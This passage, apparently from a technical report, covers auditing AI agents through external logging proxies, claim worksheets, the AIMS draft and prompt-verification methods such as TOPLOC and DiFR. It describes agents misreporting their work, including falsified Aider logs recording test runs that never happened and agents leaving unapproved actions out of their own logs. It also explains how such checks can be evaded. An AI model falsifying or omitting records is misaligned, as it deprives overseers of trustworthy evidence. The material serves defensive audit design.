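The proxy is even better suited to the refund case than these tests suggest, because every request it logs contains the text the harness sent, after the last cut. The shop could search the request that led to the refund for each archived version of the policy and record D3, D4 or "none". The harness was supposed to write this same log line, but the proxy's version would not depend on the harness being right. If the harness fetched version 4 and gave the model version 3, the proxy's line would correctly show version 3.

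Dai and colleagues didn't test this use. Their checks compare the model's messages, its tool calls and the tools' results, but skip the harness's prompts. One of the inventions they missed was in a skipped user prompt. The method also can't read a policy inside an encrypted summary from the provider, and a proxy would miss any text the provider adds on its own servers.

For the refund itself, the bank's record of the payment would be the counterpart to the exit code, because the harness doesn't write it.

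### When one company runs both writers

In the primary runs, the ledger and the harness wrote to the database through the same account, so a malicious harness could have forged ledger entries. For the third set of runs, Dai and colleagues gave them separate accounts and blocked every network route except the proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

These measures restrict the harness but not the company that runs everything. The shop could put false entries in the ledger from the start, and Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models an internal audit that uses the agent's own model family and its provider's logs, and concludes that such an audit may find nothing in the worst case. This conclusion is a warning that follows from how the paper's model treats such logs, not a measured result.

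The AI provider may hold a copy of the model calls that the operator can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the third set, and each matched the ledger exactly. For Cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, but those all matched exactly too.

But many business customers pay for a service in which the provider keeps no copy. OpenAI keeps data from its Responses API for at least 30 days by default, but under Zero Data Retention it does not store the data even when a request specifies storage. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. Anthropic briefly required 30 days' retention for its strongest models to detect attacks spread over several requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention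 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement after complaints and will have the data stored in infrastructure that only the customer controls. These arrangements protect confidentiality, but they leave no copy outside the customer's control.

A cloud service, rather than the harness, can write the log. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes how Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, can log full requests and responses. This logging is off by default and covers only calls through one of Bedrock's endpoints. The logs are stored in the customer's own account, where an administrator could probably delete them.

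*HANSARD* (2026) proposes a stronger design, with separate recorders for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegated tasks. Each recorder keeps its signing key in protected hardware and numbers its entries, so a deleted entry leaves a gap. These measures should make forgery harder, even for the operator, but the recorders can't log actions that bypass them.

The shop could start more simply by sending its auditor the digest of every request as soon as the proxy logs it, as with its receipts. An auditor who ran the proxy would have even better evidence, but would also see every customer's messages.

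### Cost and privacy

The ledger requires little time or code. The proxy added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds to each model call, and the software takes about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. Somebody has to update the format-specific lines whenever a harness changes its format.

Dai and colleagues put the necessary storage at 1.08 times the size of the harness's log, enough for one copy of that log and the outside entries. Their system used 2.78 times the log's size because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the system kept each rewrite.

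Keeping every exact prompt would take more space, since a harness usually resends the conversation with each call. If a session has 50 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation ends up 50,000 tokens long, but the 50 requests together contain 1,275,000. The shop can avoid most of this duplication by storing each passage once and having the record of each request refer to the passages it contained.

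Privacy is a bigger problem than disk space, because a complete ledger of the hiring agent would contain every CV. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs can expose such material to developers and auditors who don't need it. It calls for role-based access, limits on what the logs are used for and how long they are kept, and a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. *Who Audits Whom* suggests reserving tamper-evident storage for the most important records. The shop could, for example, keep the full request only for calls that lead to a refund, and only a policy digest for questions about opening hours.

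## One claim about an agent, checked against its records

A ledger outside the harness gives an auditor more to read, but the auditor still has to decide what the records establish. Zhao proposes settling most of that question in advance. A claim about an agent is *auditable* only if somebody specifies four things before reaching a verdict:

- the policy the agent had to follow, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
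- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for turning those records into a verdict

Before accepting a job, professional auditors check that they have suitable criteria and can get the evidence. The method adapts this check, and a claim such as "our agent is safe" fails it before anyone examines the logs.

A claim that every action met a policy can receive one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that one of the covered actions broke the policy. It is *supported* if they show that nothing is missing and that every action complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the records can show it only if the record that should contain the approval is complete for the relevant period.

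### An invented firm's emails in March

Zhao gives the example of an invented firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", but names no policy, period or record. The auditable version of this claim is that in March 2026, each external email the agent sent with an attachment met version 3 of policy P-7.

P-7 requires a *grant*, a permission issued by a program called an authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the digest of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient.

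The new claim is narrower than the old one. It excludes emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a whole batch. Zhao defends batch approval by arguing that people who have to confirm every action may start approving automatically.

Three logs are relevant to the claim: one the agent writes itself, the authorization server's log of grants, and a mail gateway's log of every external email it delivers. The verdict depends on which of these logs the auditor has and what they contain. Zhao describes five such situations.

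In the first case, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows the agent to email any domain and includes an approval step. A configuration doesn't record emails, so the auditor can't tell whether the March claim is true.

In the second situation, the auditor also has the entries from all three logs for an email called tx-19. The authorization server logged a user, Alvarez, approving the grant at 10:02:11 on 4 March. The agent's entry is from three seconds later, and the gateway logged the delivery a second after that. The recipient and the attachment's digest are the same in all three entries, so this email met P-7. To support the whole claim, the auditor would have to match every other March delivery in the same way.

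Email tx-23 went to press@example.net on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation by Alvarez in the chat window but names no grant, and the gateway confirms the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it has none for this email. How far back that period goes depends on how long a grant can last, since P-7 allows approval in advance. This email contradicts the March claim, regardless of the other emails. Alvarez may well have meant to send the document, and the firm's original sentence might even be true of this email, but a click in the agent's own window is not the grant that P-7 requires.

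For tx-31, the agent's log again lists no grant, and it also lacks the correlation identifier, a shared number that links entries about the same action in different logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage, so a grant may have existed and the verdict on this email is undecidable. A backup of the server's log could settle it. Zhao wants the auditor to report the lost log as a separate failing, not as a violation of P-7.

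In the last situation, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. The log records three emails with attachments, but the gateway records four from the agent's account, and no grant matches the fourth. A person could have sent the fourth from the same account, so we can't tell whether the agent committed a violation until some record identifies the sender.

The auditor can attribute tx-23 to the agent because the agent logged it. Without that entry, tx-23 would have looked just like the fourth email, and the verdict would have been undecidable instead of contradicted. An operator could therefore get a better verdict by logging less. Having the gateway record which program sent each email would remove this incentive, and it is one of the next steps on Zhao's worksheet for the case.

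Zhao made up these records for teaching and hasn't tested the method on a real agent. A proper test would plant known violations, delete some of the records, and count the wrong verdicts.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao also proves that some records can't support some claims, however carefully the auditor reads them, because different histories could have produced the same records.

Suppose the agent's log contains two emails, *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In one history the agent sent only those two. In another it also sent *c*, without a grant, and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never gives a false verdict must return "undecidable" for this log. The same holds whenever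 two histories leave the same records and the claim is true in only one of them.

This is why refuting a claim is much easier than supporting it. If the records establish that the agent sent tx-23, and a complete grant log has no grant for it, then every history that fits the records contains a violation, whatever further evidence emerges about other emails. To support the claim, the auditor must show that no history fitting the records contains a violation. That is impossible if the agent could have sent one more bad email without changing any record outside its control. The auditor therefore needs a record outside the agent's control that the extra email would have changed, such as the log of a gateway that every email must pass through.

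A signature can't replace that record. Email *c* was never in the agent's log, so its absence doesn't invalidate the signature or break the hash chain. A digest stored with an outside party also matches, because it covers only the entries the agent supplied. The hash chains on the 28 falsified Aider logs passed verification for much the same reason.

The argument also applies to approvals. If only the agent records them, the log could look the same even if nobody had approved anything.

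These results identify conditions necessary to support a claim, but meeting them may not be enough. For example, a gateway log provides little support for the claim if the agent can send email by another route.

### When the independent record is wrong

The proofs depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the agent and the team that runs it may omit an action from their records but never invent one. They also assume that the independent writers, here the server and the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent's team can't alter or forge those records. Finally, they assume that an approval logged under a signed-in account came from the account's owner.

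Agents can break the assumption that no entries are invented. Half of the falsified Aider logs described a test run that never took place. If entries may be invented, a claim that lacked support still lacks it, because even more histories would fit the same records. But the case against the March claim becomes weaker, because that case relies on the agent's own entry to attribute tx-23 to the agent.

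Errors in the independent records are more serious, since they can produce a confident verdict that is wrong:

| What goes wrong | Possible false verdict |
|---|---|
| The gateway fails to log an email that had no grant | supported |
| The server fails to log a genuine grant | contradicted |
| Somebody approves a grant with a stolen login | supported |
| An administrator adds a backdated grant | supported |

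The backdated grant is a realistic concern because all three logs belong to the same firm. Its identity team exports the grant log, and its IT department exports the gateway's log. "Independent" here means only that another team runs the system, and both teams may answer to a manager who would like the March claim to be true. If that manager persuaded the identity team to add a backdated grant for tx-23, the records would no longer show the violation.

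The worksheet recommends giving an outside party a digest of the agent's log. I would start with the grant log, because the verdict on tx-23 depends on it. A digest handed over on the evening of 6 March would expose a grant added in April, but not one added on the afternoon of 6 March.

Zhao also leaves out *materiality*, the professional auditor's judgement of whether an error is large enough to matter. One bad email in 10,000 contradicts the claim, just as 5,000 would, so an auditor should report the number of violations along with the verdict.

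### Every refund decision in June

Zhao doesn't apply the method to policy text in a prompt. The nearest of the six sample claims in the paper is "The deployed agent is the one we documented." Checking it requires records that identify the model, the tool schemas and controls such as approval gates, but not the policies the model received. The method extends to those fairly easily, and the refund shop can serve as the example. Suppose the shop claims that "every refund decision in June was made with version 4 in the model-visible prompt". A worksheet for this claim might look like this:

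| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | the shop's rule that the prompt for each refund decision must contain the exact text of refund policy version 4, with digest D4, and no other version |
| Actions and period | every refund the agent approved or refused from 1 to 30 June |
| Records and writers | full model requests and replies (the proxy); customers' return requests (the web form); refunds paid (the bank); policy texts with their in-force dates (the head of customer service) |
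| Decision rule | one decision without version 4, or with another version beside it, contradicts the claim; support requires a logged prompt that follows the rule for every decision; anything else is undecidable |

Filling in the table reveals gaps in the shop's sentence. A prompt containing both version 3 and version 4 would satisfy the sentence as written, so the worksheet excludes such prompts, and it also excludes summaries. One refund may also take several calls to the model, and version 4 may be in the first call but missing from the last. The shop should therefore define "the prompt for the decision" as the request to which the model replied with a refund or a refusal.

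A single record could refute the claim. In the stale store case, the proxy's copy of the request behind the 3 June refund would contain version 3 and not version 4, which contradicts the claim whatever the other June prompts contain. In the cut text case, the request would contain no refund policy. That also contradicts the claim, but only if the copy is complete and readable. Otherwise version 4 might be in the part the auditor can't see, and the decision would be undecidable, like tx-31.

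The refund was a mistake, but the shop's statement about June could still be true. Version 4 was in the prompt, and the agent broke the rule and paid anyway.

The policy digest in the harness's own log can refute the claim but can't support it. If the line for 3 June contains D3, the shop has little reason to have invented evidence against itself. But a faulty harness could log D4 on every line regardless of which policy it sent, so support has to come from the proxy.

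Even with the proxy, it would be hard to establish that no decision is missing. The bank's record covers refunds but not refusals, so the auditor also needs the list of return requests from the web form. Suppose the form received 500 requests in June and the bank paid 320 refunds. The proxy recorded 498 decisions, 318 approvals and all 180 refusals, and every prompt contains version 4 and no other version. The auditor still can't tell whether the claim is true, because two payments have no matching call to the model. A member of staff may have paid them by hand, in which case the claim doesn't cover them, or the agent may have reached a model without going through the proxy. If the agent had its own login at the bank, the payment record would show which of these happened.

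If staff did make both payments, the shop would have nearly enough evidence to support its claim. It would still need to show that customers could ask for refunds only through the form, that the network blocked every other route to a model, and that the policy archive contains the text that matches D4. The reliability of the verdict would then depend on the people who run the proxy.

### Five questions for an agent's records

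The shop could also consult existing frameworks on which records to keep. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose the framework that Zhao, one of its authors, later extended from single actions to claims. It has five dimensions, each with a question for the auditor. The last column applies them to the refunds:

| Dimension | Question | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | the order, the amount and the result |
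| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | earlier attempts, blocked calls and human approvals |
| Policy checkability | Can the record decide whether the action complied? | the purchase date and the policy version |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | the chain from customer to agent to refund tool |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | hash chains and signatures |

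Nian and colleagues prove that if deciding a rule requires a certain field, and none of the relevant log entries contains it, the rule is undecidable however many events the log holds. For the June claim, that field is the policy text in the prompt, or its digest. Without it, the log couldn't establish that even one refund followed the shop's rule.

Their scale for evidence integrity is less helpful. It rises from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs. A signed log with half the refunds missing would therefore get the top grade. Other dimensions measure coverage, but a buyer who looks only at the integrity grade could be misled. Zhao's later paper explicitly separates integrity from completeness.

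Nian and colleagues also measured the delay from keeping such records, using Aegis, their program that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Users wouldn't notice this, since a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to reply. But Aegis records only the tool's name, arguments and output, along with the time and the decision. Those records could settle a dispute about what the agent did, but not the June claim. The paper's evidence comes from the team's own tools, and the team hasn't yet fully audited a deployed agent.

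### What AIMS requires

An IETF working group is drafting rules that cover some of these records. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft on how agents identify themselves and get permission to use tools. A new version appeared in July 2026, and by September the working group on the identity of software services had adopted the draft, which it now calls AIMS. Like the receipt formats, the draft is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

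AIMS takes the same view of chat-window confirmations as the firm's P-7. They "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the agent has to tie them to a grant from the authorization server. AIMS also requires audit records to be tamper-evident and sets seven minimum fields. In the July text these are:

- the agent's verified identifier
- the user or system it acted for, if any
- the tool or resource it used
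- the action it requested and the decision
- the time and a correlation identifier
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission, and the cause

None of the fields identifies a policy version or the text given to the model. Zhao also points out that a record can omit the action's arguments, so a record of tx-23 could leave out the recipient, which an auditor needs to look for a matching grant. Zhao suggests adding the arguments to the minimum fields and having each deployment name a second writer for every kind of important action.

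Under AIMS, policies should be "versioned, reviewable", but this applies to policies on identities and permissions, such as which agents may call the refund tool. It doesn't cover the 14-day rule in the prompt. Even for permissions, the minimum fields don't include the policy version in force at the time of the decision. Kasselman and colleagues count system prompts and tool descriptions as part of an agent's context, but they don't ask anyone to log them. They also let each deployment decide how long to keep its records.

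AIMS also leaves the record format open. In *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, Munoz (2026) proposes a format based on software from his company, Keel API. A signed record contains a digest of the request as authorized, and a second contains a digest of the request as sent, so an auditor can tell whether the request changed in between.

That could help an auditor check prompts. The July draft treats the model as a resource that an agent needs permission to use, and Munoz's format has a field for a model. If the shop issued such a record for every model call, the digest of the request would cover the prompt the harness sent. The auditor could then check the proxy's copy of the 3 June prompt against that digest, if the shop had kept both.

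## Checking a recorded prompt against the output

The auditor of the June claim has to trust whoever runs the proxy. Suppose the proxy's copy of the 3 June request contains version 4 of the refund policy, and the auditor suspects that the shop later substituted it for version 3. The model might help, because it should favour different replies with a 14-day rule in its prompt than with a 30-day rule. The auditor would need a way to test whether the recorded prompt produced the recorded reply.

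### Why a rerun may give different text

An auditor can test a saved prompt by sending it to the model again, but will usually get different wording without the *seed*, a starting number for the model's random choices. Models normally choose each token partly by chance. The seed determines how those choices turn out, and a setting called *temperature* controls how large a part chance plays.

Reruns can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of an addition can change its result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of additions on a real server depends on its chips, its software and how many requests it is handling at once. This rarely matters, but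 when two tokens have almost the same score, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then follows from that token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that switching between two programs for the same step of the calculation changed a small model's text on 55% of 256 maths problems. Repeated runs with the same program differed on less than 1%. The model solved 90.2% of the problems with one program and 92.6% with the other, so its answers were much more stable than its wording. An auditor who reruns the refund should therefore compare the decisions rather than the wording.

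The model may also have changed since June. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compression, a new system prompt and different hardware among the changes that can affect a service's output. If the provider has retired the old version, nobody outside the company can rerun the prompt on it.

A close rerun needs records from two parties:

- **The shop** has to save the exact request and reply, the model version, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the seed if the service lets customers choose one.
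- **Whoever runs the model** has to save the exact weights (the model's learned numbers), the template that joins the messages into one text, the serving software and its version, the numerical precision and the type of chip. Verma adds the state of the cache and the way the server groups requests.

Even a perfect match would be weak evidence of which prompt the model was given when it approved the refund. The model might approve a 20-day return under either policy, in which case both prompts would pass the check.

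### TOPLOC: comparing the numbers inside the model

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by not generating a new reply. Instead, the auditor feeds the saved prompt and the saved reply through the model together and checks whether they fit. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, do this with *activations*, the numbers that a model computes on the way to its output:

1. While the model writes, the provider's software takes the activations from the last hidden layer, once for the prompt and then at every 32nd token of the reply.
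2. It keeps the 128 largest, because rounding affects large values least.
3. It stores these values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.
4. Later, the verifier runs the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model in a single pass and finds the 128 largest activations.
5. The verifier compares them with the stored values. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its leading digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much.

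Ong and colleagues tested altered prompts separately from altered models. For the prompts, they added one of three system prompts during generation and left it out during the check:

| Difference between generation and check | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Chips or attention software only | at most 28 |
| Added prompt: "Always praise tacos" | at least 67 |
| Added prompt: avoid opinions on homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
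| Added prompt: advertise a vitamin product | at least 95 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

The method caught every altered prompt and every substituted model, with no false alarms. The perfect score slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at error figures from the same experiments. But the gap between 28 and 67 is wide, so a slightly different limit would have given the same result.

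The refund case is harder than the tests, which each added a whole instruction. Someone falsifying the shop's log might only change "30 days" to "14 days" in a long prompt, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small prompt edits are much harder to detect.

Checking takes little computation for anyone who has the weights and a suitable graphics processor (GPU). With a 13-billion-parameter model, creating the record took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using the method to train a model on computers that the organizers didn't control. Its checks ran up to 100 times faster than generation, and checking only a random sample could reduce the computation further.

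The activations must also have been recorded at the time of the reply. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with the model can compute matching activations for any text. A shop that runs its own model could put version 4 into the saved prompt, keep the genuine approval, and create a new record that passes the check. The auditor can rule this out only if the shop deposited the original record with an outsider on 3 June.

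### DiFR: using the seed

Karvonen and colleagues propose a check, Token-DiFR, that needs no activations from the provider. It relies on a common way of choosing tokens, in which the software adds random noise to the score of every possible next token and takes the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier can reproduce the noise exactly:

1. The verifier runs the prompt and the recorded reply through its own copy of the model, which gives a score for every possible token at each position.
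2. It recreates the noise from the seed and calculates each token's total, which is the score plus the temperature times the noise.
3. At each position it subtracts the recorded token's total from the highest total. The gap is zero if the recorded token is the one the verifier would have chosen.
4. It caps very large gaps, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with the averages from honest runs.

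Suppose the reply contains "approved" at a point where the model could also have written "refused". With version 3 in the prompt, "approved" might total 5.2 and "refused" 2.7, so the gap is zero. With version 4, the totals might be 2.2 and 5.7, so the gap is 3.5. A gap that far above what rounding normally causes would suggest that version 4 was not in the prompt.

In practice one word is rarely enough. When the provider and verifier ran the same model honestly, more than 98% of their tokens matched, but many tokens also match when something is wrong. The table shows how well the check recognized four planted faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, when it could raise false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance:

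| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model compressed to 4 bits | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Less precise cache | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The verifier detected the temperature change within a few thousand tokens when it used the same hardware and software as the provider. But a refund email might have only 100 tokens, so the method is better suited to checking a month of replies than a single one.

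None of the four faults is a changed prompt. The closest evidence comes from a small test of five companies that served the same open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Replies from three of them diverged more from the reference than replies from the other two, and two of those three used an older template with an older system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably explains much of the divergence for those two companies, but they didn't separate its effect from that of other differences. Token-DiFR would therefore probably detect a substantially different prompt, but there isn't yet enough evidence to rely on it to tell version 3 of a prompt from version 4.

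A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations, much as TOPLOC does. It detected the 4-bit model from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. But it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

Token-DiFR takes one pass through the model, and the only extra thing the provider has to store is the seed. But all of these methods need the model's weights. A company that uses an open model can give its auditor everything required, while one that uses Claude or GPT would have to ask Anthropic or OpenAI to run the check.

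### Newer methods from 2026

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the verifier's work. The provider commits to the activations of every layer by publishing one short value. The verifier picks some of these activations, and the provider must reveal them with a proof that they belong to the original commitment. The verifier recomputes only the selected activations, which took 12 milliseconds without a GPU in a test with a 13-billion-parameter model. The provider's extra work took about 1% of the time needed to generate the reply.

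In their tests, the method detected 96% of attacks and TOPLOC detected 83%, with the biggest improvement on altered prompts. Baser and colleagues designed many of the attacks to get past TOPLOC, so the 83% measures how well it catches skilled forgery, not honest mistakes. It still shows that TOPLOC's perfect score doesn't extend to subtle edits. The method's detection rate stayed at about 95% or 96% on three newer models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The method depends on a one-time setup that everyone has to trust.

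Closed models need a different approach because the provider won't release the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a company prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule. For each reply, it can then prove that it holds a calculation that fits the commitment, the customer's request and the reply. The proof would fail if the provider had used a different hidden prompt, but customers wouldn't learn the contents of the committed prompt.

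This is close to what the refund auditor wants, but generating a proof takes a lot of computation. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model by current standards, took 450 seconds on a GPU, though verifying a proof of that size took only about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The default settings also tolerate errors in just under half of the generated tokens. Reducing that to 10% would multiply the work of proving by about 6.6, and even then a provider could change "refused" to "approved" in a long reply. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee, because the method is meant to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model.

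### A signature from the processor

*Hardware attestation* replaces recalculation with trust in a chip. Some processors can run a program in an *enclave*, an encrypted area that the rest of the computer can't read or change, and sign a statement about what is running there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system of this kind to show users that they are talking to a model that has passed a particular safety test. It handles a reply in four steps:

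1. The enclave starts from a fixed software image. The chip records digests of its firmware and of this image, which together form the *measurement*.
2. The provider loads the model, and the program in the enclave checks the digest of the weights against the one from the safety test.
3. The user sends an encrypted prompt, and the program runs the model on it.
4. The chip signs a statement that contains the measurement, the model's digest, the prompt, the reply and the test result.

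The measurement covers only the software. The program adds the prompt to the signed statement, so an auditor also has to examine the program to confirm that it signs the same text it gives the model. A different program could have an equally valid measurement and never record a prompt.

Retrieved documents have no separate entry. If the shop's harness runs outside the enclave and sends in a finished prompt, the signature covers the refund policy as part of that prompt. The auditor could search the signed text for version 3 and version 4, just as with the proxy's log. But the signature can't prove which document store the policy came from or whether the policy was in force.

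The shop could also misuse a genuine signature by repeatedly sending the enclave a prompt with version 4 until the model happened to approve the refund, then presenting that run as the original. To prevent this, the enclave's statement should include the refund number and the time, and the shop should send the statement to the auditor before paying.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow because its enclave couldn't use a GPU. It ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter model at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, so a 100-token reply would take almost a minute. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

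The user also has to trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon in the prototype. Song objects that this only moves the trust from the AI provider to the vendor's keys and firmware. That matters less in the refund case, because the vendor has no obvious interest in which policy a shop's agent read.

### An outsider with no logs

A customer of the shop has no saved prompts, seeds or signatures, but can ask the agent questions. Levin and colleagues' *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025) introduced a test for this situation, called Prompt Detective. As *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes the method, it checks whether a service's replies differ from those the same model gives under a known prompt:

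1. The tester chooses a set of questions and asks each one several times, both of the service and of the model with the known prompt.
2. Software turns every reply into an embedding, as in document search, and averages the embeddings for each side.
3. It calculates how similar the two averages are.
4. It mixes the replies to each question, splits them at random into two new groups, and calculates the similarity again. It repeats this many times.

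If the real groups are less similar than almost all the random ones, the two prompts probably differ. If there is no clear difference, the prompts may be the same, or the tester may have asked too few questions or the wrong ones, such as questions about opening hours when only the refund period had changed.

The tester also needs access to the same model and a candidate prompt, which outsiders lacked in Grok's case.

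Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, tested a related method on a much larger scale, with 288,000 replies from four families of models. The method was meant to help companies find out whether somebody had copied their system prompt. The choice of prompt explained 24% of the variation in the replies. When both sides used the same model, the method scored 0.876 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

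The test still worked when somebody had reworded the copied prompt. This is useful for catching copies but a drawback for an auditor, because the test may also treat versions 3 and 4 of a policy as the same prompt. It is easy to fool, too. Adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone reduced the score on one set of short answers from 0.978 to 0.547, little better than guessing.

Outsiders also have trouble telling a changed prompt from a changed model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, describes a test that compares samples from a service with samples from the original weights. With about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77% across various changes. But *AgentProv* (2026) found that adding a system message containing a single space caused the test to flag three of five models as different, although their weights were the same.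 This is a practical problem because 44% of the 75 commercial endpoints examined departed from the model's official template, and some added hidden system prompts.

*AgentProv* instead examines how a model uses tools. Its test raised no false alarms with the single space or a short system message, but a long system message caused a false alarm one time in five. The test is therefore better at identifying the model and worse at noticing a new prompt. An outsider who wants to know what changed would need both kinds of test.

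### What each check could add to the refund case

| Check | Who can run it | What a pass supports | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation (TOPLOC, DiFR) | anyone with the weights | the recorded prompt and reply fit this model | one pass through the model |
| Hardware attestation | the operator creates the statement, and anyone can verify it | the measured program received this prompt and returned this reply | about 48 times the GPU price in the prototype |
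| Statistical test | anyone who can query the service and has a candidate prompt | the service usually behaves as it would under that prompt | many queries, and no help with a single past reply |

Attestation works best for a dispute about one refund, because the signed statement includes the prompt itself and the length of the reply doesn't matter. Recalculation makes more sense for a company that runs an open model and wants to check thousands of replies. A statistical test is mainly useful to people the company won't help.

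None of these checks can show that the policy was correct or that the model relied on it. If an out-of-date document store supplied version 3 for the prompt, an accurate record of the mistaken refund would pass. An accurate record would also pass if the prompt contained version 4 but the model ignored it and approved the refund anyway.

A shop that uses a closed model would find it much simpler to compare the proxy's copy of the 3 June request with the AI provider's copy, if one still exists. The comparison would reveal a two-character edit that the statistical methods could easily miss, and it wouldn't require running the model again.
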